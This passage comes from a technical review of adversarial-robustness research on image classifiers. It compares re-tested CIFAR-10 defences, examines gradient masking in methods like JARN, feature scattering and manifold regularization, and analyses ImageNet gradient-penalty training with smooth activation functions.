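| Manifold regularization, revised version | 69.95 | 40.54 | 36.90 |
| MMC alone | 93.52 | 31.4 | 0.00 |
| MMC with adversarial training | 80.89 | 55.0 | 43.48 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25 | 68.7 | 36.45 |
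| Bilateral adversarial training, weaker of two models | 92.82 | 66.9 | 26.93 |

Croce and Hein did not test manifold regularization. The clean and AutoAttack figures for its first version come from RobustBench, and the reported figure is Jin and Rinard's own. Their network had a clean accuracy of 90.91%, which differs from RobustBench's figure, so the RobustBench model may have different weights. All the figures for the revised version are Jin and Rinard's, including the AutoAttack figure, which they measured with a form of the attack that needs slightly more computation. Croce and Hein retrained JARN, but its clean accuracy is almost the same as in Chan and colleagues' paper. RobustBench labels the 83.11% CURE model a ResNet-18, although both the original paper and the re-test give that result for the WideResNet.

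Neither the 2020 re-test nor the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 list includes Ross and Doshi-Velez's input gradient penalty, Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference version, or the penalties on the size of the Jacobian. The nearest substitute for a re-test is a double backpropagation baseline that Chan and colleagues trained for their own comparison. It had 28.3% accuracy under FGSM and 0.05% under five-step PGD. However, its clean accuracy of 95.7% was higher than the undefended network's 95.0%, so the penalty was probably too weak for a fair test.

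Among the methods Croce and Hein tested, LLR almost matched TRADES and was 8.8 points more robust than PGD training. Much of that lead probably comes from other differences between the two models, since it was only three points when Qin and colleagues trained both methods on the same architecture. CURE was less robust than PGD training, but its larger network was more robust than all three adversarial training variants at the bottom of the table. A method's family was therefore a poor predictor of whether its published figure would hold up when re-tested.

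In 2020, unusually high clean accuracy without extra training data was a reason to doubt a defence's reported robustness. Among the 25 models that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, nine had a clean accuracy above 89%. Eight of those lost more than 15 points of robust accuracy when re-tested. The ninth, which had been trained with a large set of additional unlabelled images, lost three. Of the 16 models with lower clean accuracy, only MMC with adversarial training lost more than six points. High clean accuracy is a weaker warning sign now, because models trained on synthetic images exceed 93% and still score above 70% under AutoAttack.

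### Two ways of overestimating robustness

The results of the separate attacks help explain why some figures fell so far. Each entry is the accuracy remaining under one attack.

| Model | Automatic PGD, cross-entropy | Automatic PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 |
| LLR | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 |
| CURE, WideResNet-28-10 | 41.72 | 38.50 | 38.97 | 47.69 |
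| Feature scattering | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 |
| MMC alone | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 |
| JARN | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 |

Against PGD training, LLR and CURE, the three gradient-based attacks give results within about three points of each other, and the gradient-free Square Attack is less effective than any of them. This pattern is expected when gradients are informative.

On feature scattering and MMC, the Square Attack finds more adversarial examples than PGD on the cross-entropy. Changing only the loss that PGD maximizes lowers accuracy under attack by 27 points for feature scattering and 89 points for MMC. These networks masked the gradient of the cross-entropy, so PGD failed in the original evaluations, and its failure was misinterpreted as robustness.

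The effect of step size is further evidence of gradient masking in feature scattering. Against the PGD-trained network, Croce and Hein's fixed-step PGD was slightly stronger with small steps, leaving 44.93% accuracy with steps of a tenth of the budget and 46.46% with steps of twice the budget. Against feature scattering, the large steps were stronger, leaving 57.31% accuracy compared with 67.38% for the small ones. Croce and Hein compare PGD with such large steps to an informed random search. Since this worked better than following the gradient in small steps, the gradient of the feature scattering model is probably misleading.

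Feature scattering's training method may explain this. Its inner search maximizes the distance between the internal features of a perturbed batch and those of the clean images. The resulting perturbations are not necessarily the ones that raise the classification loss most. Training on them gave the network some real robustness, but didn't ensure that the loss would stay low under the perturbations an attacker would search for.

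JARN's gradients worked well enough for PGD to break it, but Chan and colleagues had stopped the attack too early. Accuracy was 67.2% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with five steps, 27.6% with ten and 15.5% with twenty. Each doubling of the steps removed almost half of the remaining accuracy, a clear sign that the attack had not converged. Ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy to 1.9%. The accuracy of the PGD-trained network in the same paper fell only from 47.3% with ten steps to 45.9% with twenty.

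Chan and colleagues had checked for gradient masking by transferring adversarial images from other networks. These images succeeded less often than direct attacks, so the researchers concluded that JARN's robustness did not depend on masking. The re-test supports their conclusion about masking, but a network can have useful gradients and still have almost no robustness.

### Why JARN did not produce robustness

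JARN is based on the observation that adversarially trained networks have input gradients that loosely resemble the image, while the gradients of ordinary networks look like noise. Chan and colleagues asked whether training a network to have image-like gradients would also make it robust. They passed the input gradient through a small adaptor network and trained the classifier to fool a discriminator, another network trained to distinguish adapted gradients from real images.

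Their theoretical argument uses a bound from earlier work. Let $\rho$ be the first-order distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary, $g$ the gradient of the gap between the two highest logits, and $C$ a positive constant. Then

$$\rho(x) \le \frac{|x^\top g|}{\|g\|} + \frac{C}{\|g\|}.$$

The first term measures how closely the gradient aligns with the image. Increasing it raises an upper limit on robustness, but robustness itself may not increase.

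The training loss has the same gap. It rewards a gradient for looking like an image after the adaptor has transformed it, and the adaptor can also rescale it. The training loss doesn't directly limit how large the gradient is or how quickly it changes within the budget. CURE and LLR, by contrast, penalize nonlinearity directly.

### The two versions of manifold regularization

Jin and Rinard's method failed in its first version and did much better after revision, although neither version uses an attack or an input gradient during training. The first version has two penalties. One compares the network's outputs for different images in the same batch, and divides the squared difference by the squared distance between the images:

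$$\frac{\|f(x_i) - f(x_j)\|_2^2}{\|x_i - x_j\|_2^2}.$$

The other penalty compares the network's internal state at $x+\rho$ and $x-\rho$, where $\rho$ is a random corner of the $\ell_\infty$ budget, with every entry equal to $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. A ReLU network stays linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so the penalty discourages switching. For a ReLU with inputs $a$ and $b$ at these two points, the penalty depends on $|\tanh(8a) - \tanh(8b)|$.

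Neither penalty is a good measure of the effect of the worst perturbation in the budget. Two photographs are much further apart than an image and its adversarial example, so a network can vary smoothly between photographs and still change sharply close to each one. The random corners are close enough to the image, but the effects of changes with random signs mostly cancel, as in the linear example at the start. The second penalty also becomes small when $a$ and $b$ are large and have the same sign, even if they differ greatly, because tanh levels off.

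The first version kept 70.08% accuracy under PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts, so too few attack steps cannot explain its fall to 1.35%, although they do explain JARN's fall. Gradient masking is the most likely explanation, but some doubt remains because RobustBench does not show which of the four attacks succeeded and the weights may have differed.

In the revised version, Jin and Rinard changed the first penalty to compare the outputs at the two opposite corners, $\|f(x+\rho) - f(x-\rho)\|_2^2$. This makes a large difference. If the network is linear across the budget, with Jacobian $J$, the outputs differ by $2J\rho$. Averaging over the random signs gives

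$$\mathbb{E}_\rho\,\|2J\rho\|_2^2 = 4\epsilon^2\|J\|_F^2.$$

The revised penalty is therefore a Jacobian penalty that needs no double backpropagation. Random directions are enough because a small Frobenius norm limits the change in the outputs in every direction. This works only if the network is close to linear for all perturbations within the budget, which the activation penalty encourages. The two penalties thus limit the slope and the linearization error, the two quantities in Finlay and Oberman's bound.

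Jin and Rinard's ablation supports this account. With only the activation penalty, the network had 90.24% clean accuracy and 24.87% accuracy under PGD. With only the output penalty, it had 34.74% clean accuracy and 20.11% under PGD. With both penalties, it had 69.95% clean accuracy, 40.54% under PGD, and 36.90% under the stronger attack.

That robust accuracy is respectable for training without attacks, but the method's clean accuracy was 17 points below that of PGD training. Jin and Rinard also trained a much smaller network and used exact verification to prove that 21.04% of test images had no adversarial example at 8/255, so the method produces at least some real robustness.

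### Whether an inner search makes the difference

The regularizers that kept their robustness were those whose training used a direction that an attacker might take. LLR's training includes a PGD search, and CURE's takes one step along the sign of the input gradient. The regularizers that lost their robustness used no such direction. JARN adds only random noise to its training images, and the first version of manifold regularization uses random corners. MMC used alone also fits this pattern, since it only changes the loss.

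The closest to a direct comparison is MMC, which Croce and Hein tested with and without adversarial training. Accuracy fell to 0.00% without it and 43.48% with it. The two networks also had different architectures, a ResNet-110 and a ResNet-32, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. The random-direction penalties GradAlign and ELLE also gave little robustness when training included no attacked images.

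Five regularized models is a small sample. If two of the five had survived for unrelated reasons, there would be a one in ten chance that they were exactly the two that follow a gradient. That calculation is generous to the rule, which was devised after the results were known and counts CURE's single step as a search. The models also differ in architecture, penalty strength and clean accuracy. The three that failed all had clean accuracies above 90%, so their penalties may have been too weak. The sample is also not random, since several research groups did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not supply a model.

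Robustness does not require an inner search for bad perturbations. The revised manifold regularization uses no such search and reached 36.90%. RobustBench also lists a small network trained for verification, with 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% under AutoAttack and 32.24% provable robust accuracy. Such training can limit the worst case without an inner search.

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a defence will hold up when re-tested. Feature scattering searches for perturbations during training and still lost 24 points of robust accuracy. Croce and Hein also tested a defence that trains several networks to make different mistakes. Its robust accuracy fell to about 1% or less both with and without added adversarial training, at a perturbation budget of only 0.02. The type of adversarial training matters here, since FGSM training can collapse completely.

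A broader explanation fits more of these cases. A regularizer seems to work when its penalty limits, by any method, how much the outputs or the loss can change anywhere in the budget. Following the gradient efficiently finds the directions that matter, whereas random directions help only if the penalty turns many of them into a limit on all directions. A proper test would keep the penalty, network and clean accuracy the same and vary only how training chooses the perturbation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' 2024 ImageNet classifiers, trained with a gradient penalty, are another case against any simple rule about inner searches.

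### Later re-tests

AutoAttack's scores are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks to RobustBench, partly to stop new defences from adapting to AutoAttack alone. The leaderboard records the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

In its April 2026 copy, this figure is more than one point below the AutoAttack score for only four of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models. All four networks contain an unusual component. One adds a block based on differential equations to an adversarially trained network, which raised the score from 66.56% to 71.28%. An attack using adversarial images made on the original network then lowered it to 64.20%, below the original network's score. Another replaces the ReLUs with a discontinuous activation function, and running AutoAttack's component attacks with more restarts lowered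 its accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

For CURE, LLR, PGD training and TRADES, the AutoAttack score is still the lowest known robust accuracy on the leaderboard. This is only mildly reassuring, because the leaderboard's warning for potentially unreliable evaluations is marked "Unknown" for all four, and researchers have less reason to attack models far from the top. Results from the stronger attack ensembles of 2022 and 2026 suggest that AutoAttack usually overestimates robust accuracy only slightly for robust models at the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget.

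According to *Auto-ART*, Li and others showed at the 2025 ICLR conference that TRADES can mask gradients with some combinations of batch size, learning rate and $\beta$, and proposed adding Gaussian noise to fix this. The TRADES network in the 2020 re-test has no obvious sign of masking. Its accuracy was 55.28% under PGD on the cross-entropy, 53.10% under the targeted attack and 59.43% under the Square Attack. The finding by Li and others is still a reason to test each new TRADES model separately, even when it uses a familiar recipe.

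*Auto-ART* also screened ten adversarially trained models from RobustBench and flagged two for possible gradient masking, including Wong and colleagues' fast-trained network. It flags a model when the average length of the input gradient exceeds 0.1, which is an odd criterion because saturation makes gradients small. The flag on the fast-trained network looks like a false alarm, because in Croce and Hein's results its accuracy was 45.90% under PGD on the cross-entropy, 43.22% under the targeted attack and 53.32% under the Square Attack, a pattern much like that of the PGD-trained network.

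The same 2026 preprint reports attacks on the ten models under several norms. Accuracy under the worst norm was on average 23.5 points lower than $\ell_\infty$ accuracy. Some loss was predictable because the models were trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The size of the drop also depends on the perturbation budget chosen for each norm.

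## The ImageNet comparison with smooth activation functions

Croce and Hein's re-test did not include a plain input gradient penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later trained ImageNet classifiers with one and tested them with AutoAttack at the standard budget of 4/255. Their main model reached 92% of the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, using 63% of the compute per batch. Earlier gradient penalties had struggled, and they attribute their success to smooth activation functions.

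### The penalty and the training recipe

The training loss is

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{CE}}\, L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda_{\mathrm{GN}}\, \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\, \|g\|_1,$$

with $\epsilon = 4/255$, $\sigma = 0.225$, $\lambda_{\mathrm{CE}} = 0.8$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{GN}} = 1.2$. The division by $\sigma$ is there because ImageNet networks receive normalized pixel values, which have had a mean subtracted and been divided by a standard deviation of about 0.225. Changing a pixel by $\epsilon$ therefore changes the network's input by $\epsilon/\sigma$. Equal weights would give the first-order approximation to the worst-case loss. Weights of 0.8 and 1.2 make the penalty one and a half times as strong relative to the cross-entropy, as if the budget were 6/255.

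Training uses no adversarial images, and double backpropagation computes the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights. The main network is Swin-B, a transformer with 88 million weights that uses the smooth GeLU activation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from weights already trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet. This let them train for 100 epochs instead of 300, or about one week instead of three on eight graphics cards.

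For comparison, they trained the same network on PGD-3 images from the same starting weights, also for 100 epochs. It reached a robust accuracy of 56.12%, almost identical to the 56.16% of the public Swin-B from the study whose recipe they followed, so the baseline is strong. They used that recipe unchanged for adversarial training but adjusted the learning rate and batch size for training with the penalty.

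Training with the penalty was delicate. The penalty's size changes drastically in the first updates, so the researchers increased its weight gradually over five epochs. Even smooth networks collapsed if the initial learning rate was too high or if the optimizer, unlike Adam, did not adapt its step size to each parameter.

### Accuracy and cost per batch

The table gives accuracy in percent, under AutoAttack at three budgets, and the measured time per batch on the same eight graphics cards.

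| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.749 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.848 |
| PGD-3 at 4/255 | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.943 |

At 4/255, the penalty's robust accuracy is 4.5 points below that of adversarial training, and clean accuracy is about the same. Nearly all the reported accuracies are multiples of 0.02 percentage points, which suggests a test set of 5,000 images and a margin of error of about 1.4 points for each robust accuracy. The gap at 4/255 is too large to be chance, but the 0.4-point gap at 1/255 could be. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 might be wider if they had also trained the adversarial network at those budgets. Under PGD-100, at budgets of up to 32/255, the gap widened but stayed below ten points.

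Another 30 epochs with a stronger penalty (weights of 0.6 and 1.4) raised robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy to about 76.3%. This was the highest robust accuracy at any weight tested, but it is still 3.6 points below that of adversarial training, which also has higher clean accuracy.

Whether the penalty takes less computation than adversarial training depends on the number of attack steps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count two passes through the network for ordinary training, five for the penalty and eight for PGD-3. PGD-3 needs two passes for each of its three attack steps and two for the weight update. By the same count, one-step adversarial training takes four passes, one fewer than the penalty.

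They also tried one-step training with a random start on Swin-B, and it suffered catastrophic overfitting. At epoch 57, the network classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.78% under PGD-100. Just before the collapse, at epoch 43, it was only 0.8 points less robust than the penalized network under PGD-10, so the penalty's main advantage over one-step training here is stability. They did not try any of the published remedies for the collapse, or PGD-2, which would take six passes.

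### Why ReLUs defeat the penalty

To isolate the effect of the activation function, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with either GeLU or SiLU (also known as Swish), two smooth functions that resemble a ReLU with a rounded corner. GeLU multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and SiLU multiplies $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

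The replacement reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained each network, including an unaltered ReLU network, for three epochs. They then trained copies of each for 50 epochs with PGD-3 or with the gradient penalty, this time with equal weights of 0.5. All accuracies are in percent, and robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | PGD-3, clean | PGD-3, robust |
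|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty and by one point with adversarial training. The low clean accuracy of the penalized ReLU network shows that it failed to learn the task, which is a different problem from gradient masking.

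Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain the failure by noting that the input gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to lower a penalty on it. Suppose a hidden unit receives a pixel through a weight of 2 and passes its output on with a weight of 1. With a ReLU, the unit contributes 2 to the output's gradient when its input is positive and nothing when its input is negative. If a weight update raises its input from $-0.1$ to 0.1, the contribution jumps from 0 to 2, but the derivative before the update was zero and so predicted no change. With a GeLU, the contribution rises from 0.84 to 1.16, and the derivative correctly predicts this rise of 0.32.

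Etmann had argued that averaging over a batch would smooth out the jumps. Averaging does smooth the penalty, but it doesn't correct the computed derivative. Suppose the unit's input is spread evenly between $-1$ and 1 across the training images. Half the images activate the ReLU, so the average contribution is 1. Raising the unit's bias by 0.2 activates 60% of them and raises the average to 1.2. The average penalty therefore depends on the bias, but backpropagation gives a derivative of zero for every image, so the average derivative is also zero.

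Adversarial training largely avoids this problem because its weight update uses only first derivatives of the loss. A ReLU's output is continuous, so the loss barely changes when a unit switches on.

The same reasoning may explain why Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty did much better than their exact one. Finite differences compare the loss at two images, so the penalty accounts for units that switch on or off between them, and its weight gradient needs no second derivatives. Their ResNet-50 kept about 90% top-5 clean accuracy on ImageNet, so a ReLU network can learn with some form of gradient penalty.

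The ResNet-50 test used one training recipe and one penalty strength, and the ReLU network might have learned with a weaker penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they call smoothness the deciding factor, since their results show that the optimizer and the initial learning rate can also make training fail.

### Smooth activations in adversarial training

Results from other experiments differ on how much smoothness helps adversarial training. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* describes how Xie and others replaced ReLUs with smooth functions in ImageNet networks trained on a single-step attack. This technique, smooth adversarial training, raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and its clean accuracy by 0.9 points, without extra computation. Smooth functions are supposed to help the attack find harder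 adversarial examples during training and to improve the weight updates.

That gain of nine points is much larger than the one-point gain in the ResNet-50 test above. The number of attack steps may explain part of the difference, because a one-step attack relies only on the gradient at its starting point, while PGD-3 can correct its direction. The training recipes also differ in other ways. The contrast between 23 points and one is therefore specific to a particular recipe and doesn't show in general how much more the penalty depends on smoothness than adversarial training does.

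Smoothness is also a matter of degree. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply an activation function bends. One of their functions is

$$\frac{z}{1 + e^{-\alpha z}},$$

which is SiLU at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches a ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. Its largest second derivative, at $z = 0$, is $\alpha/2$. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three forms of adversarial training, including TRADES, and consistently found the highest robust accuracy when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. SiLU, at 0.5, is far below this range.

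These are their results, in percent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The training method is DAJAT, a form of adversarial training with added data augmentation.

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23 | 51.37 |
| GeLU | 0.798 | 84.88 | 51.69 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53 | 48.08 |
| Tuned function, $\alpha = 14$ | 7 | 87.24 | 54.79 |

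GeLU was about as good as ReLU here, and SiLU was three points worse, although SiLU had been slightly better than both on ImageNet. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* favours SiLU because it reduces robust overfitting, with the loss on attacked test images still falling late in training. The two findings are compatible because a function can overfit less and still reach a lower final accuracy.

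Yu and colleagues attribute the best range of curvature to the flatness of the loss. Activations that bend too little limit what the network can represent, while those that bend too sharply make the loss change abruptly as the weights change. The evidence is indirect, because they measured flatness on networks with ordinary training. They also trained only one network per setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

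None of their experiments used a gradient penalty, and the best range for a penalty could well be lower. With the tuned function, the contribution of the hidden unit in the earlier example would rise from about $-0.05$ to 2.05 when its input goes from $-0.1$ to 0.1. The derivative predicts a rise of 1.03, about half the true rise of 2.10. That is better than the ReLU's prediction of zero but much worse than GeLU's. Smaller weight updates would reduce the error but also slow training.

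### Checks for gradient masking

A network trained to have small gradients needs extra scrutiny because tiny gradients can stall PGD without making images safe, as saturation can. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues observed this in an undefended ResNet-50, which still classified 0.25% of 10,000 images correctly under PGD-10. On those images, the input gradient had an average $\ell_1$ norm of only 0.030, compared with 3,021 on the images where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack then reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

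For the penalized Swin-B, they ran a series of checks based on Carlini and colleagues' list. The table gives the accuracy remaining at 4/255.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD-100, $\ell_2$ gradient direction within the $\ell_\infty$ budget | 65 |
| PGD-100 images transferred from the adversarially trained Swin-B | 63.59 |
| PGD-100 | 54 |
| Standard AutoAttack | 51.58 |
| AutoAttack with 200 steps instead of 100 | 51.56 |
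| AutoAttack with two extra attacks | 51.50 |

The extra attacks were PGD on the untargeted difference-of-logits ratio and an untargeted version of FAB. They took more than five times as much computation and fooled the network on only 0.08% more images. Doubling the steps of every attack except the Square Attack made even less difference. The transferred images fooled the network less often than direct PGD did, although they came from a robust network with the same architecture. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the budget grew.

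The small difference in accuracy between PGD and AutoAttack is the most reassuring result, because it means that replacing the cross-entropy with other losses exposed little further weakness. A similar change by Croce and Hein lowered the accuracy of feature scattering by 27 points.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for their network. They correctly point out that AutoAttack already includes targeted, boundary and gradient-free attacks, but a fixed set of attacks can miss gradient masking, as happened with Boytsov and colleagues' networks. Running the same attacks for more steps only tests whether they have converged. The targeted attacks also try only nine of the 999 wrong classes.

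They also report no separate result for the Square Attack, so readers cannot check whether it succeeded less often than the gradient attacks. In Boytsov and colleagues' single networks, the clearest sign of masking was that the Square Attack succeeded more often. The evidence makes severe masking unlikely, but it does not amount to the adaptive evaluation that Tramèr and colleagues call for.

### Re-measurement in 2026

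Reznik and colleagues measured the penalized Swin-B again in 2026, along with a larger penalized model, Swin-L, that RobustBench also distributes. They tested all models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, so the results are directly comparable. The table also includes models of the same size from MIMIR, an adversarial training method with its own pretraining stage, and the PGD-3 Swin-L from the earlier leaderboard discussion. The budget is 4/255, and all figures are percentages.

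| Network and training | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, gradient penalty | 79.1 | 55.6 | 53.1 |
| Swin-B, MIMIR | 77.6 | 59.9 | 57.7 |
| Swin-L, gradient penalty | 79.6 | 58.9 | 55.5 |
| Swin-L, MIMIR | 79.0 | 64.4 | 61.4 |
| Swin-L, PGD-3 | 79.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |

The penalized Swin-B scored 1.5 points higher than in the original test, probably because this sample is slightly easier. The PGD-3 Swin-L also scored higher on this sample, at 62.3% compared with 59.56% on the larger set of images that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used.

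The penalized Swin-B is 4.6 points less robust than the MIMIR model of the same size, but its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher. The robustness gap is almost the same as in the original comparison. For Swin-L, the gap is about six or seven points. Each figure has a margin of error of around three points, so this is only weak evidence that the gap grows with network size.

Switching from PGD-100 to AutoAttack lowered the penalized models' accuracy by 2.5 and 3.4 points, and the MIMIR models' by 2.2 and 3.0. The similar drops are another sign that the penalty did not simply make adversarial examples harder to find with the cross-entropy gradient. But the re-measurement used the same standard attacks as the original, so it provides no new evidence about robustness to adaptive attacks.

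### Where the gap comes from

At clean images, the two kinds of training produced very similar loss surfaces. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the average $\ell_2$ length of the input gradient, the largest curvature in any direction, and the squared linearity error that ELLE penalizes.

| Swin-B training | Gradient length | Largest curvature | Linearity error within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
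| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 | 0.00355 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.0000186 |
| PGD-3 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.0000082 |

The penalty reduced the curvature by a factor of about a million, although the training loss contains no curvature term. This weakens the objection that first-order penalties ignore curvature, at least for this architecture. However, these figures are averages, and the values vary greatly between images. The linearity error is also still more than twice as large with the penalty as with adversarial training.

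For each of 1,000 images, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved in a straight line from the clean image to an adversarial image made with PGD-5, and measured the loss, the $\ell_1$ gradient norm and the curvature along the way. The penalized and adversarially trained networks started with similar gradient norms. As the perturbation grew, the gradient norm rose in both, but faster in the penalized network, whose curvature also spiked shortly after the start. The penalized network had the lower loss very close to the clean image, but the adversarially trained one did further out.

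A simple example shows how this could produce a gap that grows with the budget. Let $v$ be the fraction of the budget used, and suppose the slope of the loss along the attack is $1 + v$ in one network and $1 + 2v$ in another. The loss then rises by $v + v^2/2$ in the first network and $v + v^2$ in the second. At a quarter of the budget the rises are 0.28 and 0.31, which are hard to tell apart, but at the full budget they are 1.5 and 2. The difference, $v^2/2$, is 16 times as large at the full budget of 4/255 as at 1/255.

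The measured accuracy gaps of 0.4, 1.2 and 4.5 points at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 grow at a roughly similar rate. This is only a consistency check, because accuracy is not proportional to loss and the smallest gap is within the margin of error. The pattern does fit the explanation that PGD-3 trains on the loss far from the clean image, while the penalty controls the slope of the loss only at the clean image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalized network may have overfitted to clean examples.

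The matching averages may also hide a difference in gradients on clean images. The adversarially trained network had large gradients on most of the clean images it misclassified, whereas a penalized network had small gradients on many of its mistakes. If the overall averages are equal and the adversarially trained network has larger gradients on its mistakes, its gradients on correctly classified images must be smaller. This comparison used the version with the stronger penalty, so it may not apply exactly to the main model, but it suggests that the penalty shrinks some gradients on misclassified images, where smaller gradients do not improve robust accuracy.

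### Penalizing the gradient at perturbed images

If the penalty falls short because it acts only at clean images, applying it to perturbed images as well should help. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues first added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4/255 to the training images and trained the penalized network for ten more epochs. Robust accuracy rose from 51.66% to 52.04%, which could be chance. Random noise is a poor substitute for the attack direction, as the results for GradAlign and ELLE without attacked images also suggest.

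They then combined the two methods by applying the loss and its gradient penalty to PGD-3 images. One epoch of this training, starting from the adversarially trained Swin-B, raised robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.20% to 76.62%. The gain is within the margin of error and smaller than the loss in clean accuracy.

A single epoch is a weak test, since the combination might do better over a full training run. It would also take more computation. By the earlier count, each batch would need 11 passes, six for the attack and five for the penalized update, compared with eight for PGD-3 alone. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that a gradient penalty combined well with FGSM training, but FGSM is a much weaker attack than PGD-3, which left more room for improvement.

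### Aligning the gradient with image edges

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also revisited the idea behind JARN, that image-like gradients might produce robustness. In their two robust Swin-B networks, the gradient was strongest near edges in the image. The correlation between the logarithms of gradient size and edge strength was about 0.56 in these networks and about $-0.45$ in the ordinary network.

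A network trained to align the gradient of a class logit with a map of the image's edges, without a penalty on the gradient's size, reached 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was about 60% of that of adversarial training. JARN had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The datasets, budgets and architectures differ, so it is unclear why one method worked and the other failed.

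Image-like gradients were not sufficient for robustness. Another version aligned the gradient's absolute value with the edges. Its gradients looked like the image but flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel, and the network was not robust. An attacker needs the signs, which the absolute value discards. The masking checks described above cover only the network with the gradient penalty, so the 35.02% rests on standard AutoAttack alone.

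### The CIFAR-10 result

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18 that applies normalization and activation before each convolution. They trained the penalty and PGD-3 networks for 300 epochs. The PGD attack in the table uses 50 steps and five restarts.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 77.74 | 46.66 | 39.60 |
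| PGD-3 | 69.81 | 48.85 | 42.05 |

The penalized network has eight points more clean accuracy than the adversarially trained baseline and only 2.5 points less robust accuracy, but that baseline is weak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained the same architecture with PGD-10 and reached 81.9% clean accuracy and 50.0% under a PGD attack with ten restarts. Even their PGD-2 network reached 82.2% and 48.4%. Both of their networks have higher clean accuracy than the penalized network and are more robust to PGD.

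Results under AutoAttack support the same conclusion. Wong and colleagues' fast-trained network, also a PreActResNet-18, kept about 43.2% accuracy when Croce and Hein re-tested it. That is more than the PGD-3 baseline here, even though Wong and colleagues trained with a one-step attack. Yu and colleagues' ReLU network, a nearly identical ResNet-18 trained with a stronger recipe, reached 51.37%, almost 12 points above the network trained with the gradient penalty. The baseline's label gives a training budget of 4/255, the ImageNet value, although the test budget was 8/255. If the label is correct, training at half the test budget would explain some of the lost robustness, but not the low clean accuracy, which a smaller budget should have raised.

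The description of this experiment does not specify the activation function either. A PreActResNet-18 normally uses ReLUs, and if this one did, the penalty can work on small images without smooth activations.

The training recipe may have limited both methods' accuracy. The ordinary network in the same experiment reached only 89.38% clean accuracy after 50 epochs, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 reached 94.9%. A better recipe might improve the penalty's results too, but the published comparison doesn't show that the penalty offers a better balance of clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than well-tuned adversarial training.

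## Training time and lost clean accuracy

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training with the gradient penalty took 37% less time per batch than PGD-3 training. That figure depends on the number of attack steps and covers only part of the work of producing a robust network. Both methods also reduce clean accuracy. In that comparison, the two robust networks were six to seven percentage points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary one.

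### Counting network passes

Adversarial training with $K$ attack steps takes $2(K+1)$ passes through the network per update, and an exact gradient penalty takes about five. The penalty is therefore slower than one-step adversarial training, which takes four passes, and faster than adversarial training with two or more steps, which takes at least six.

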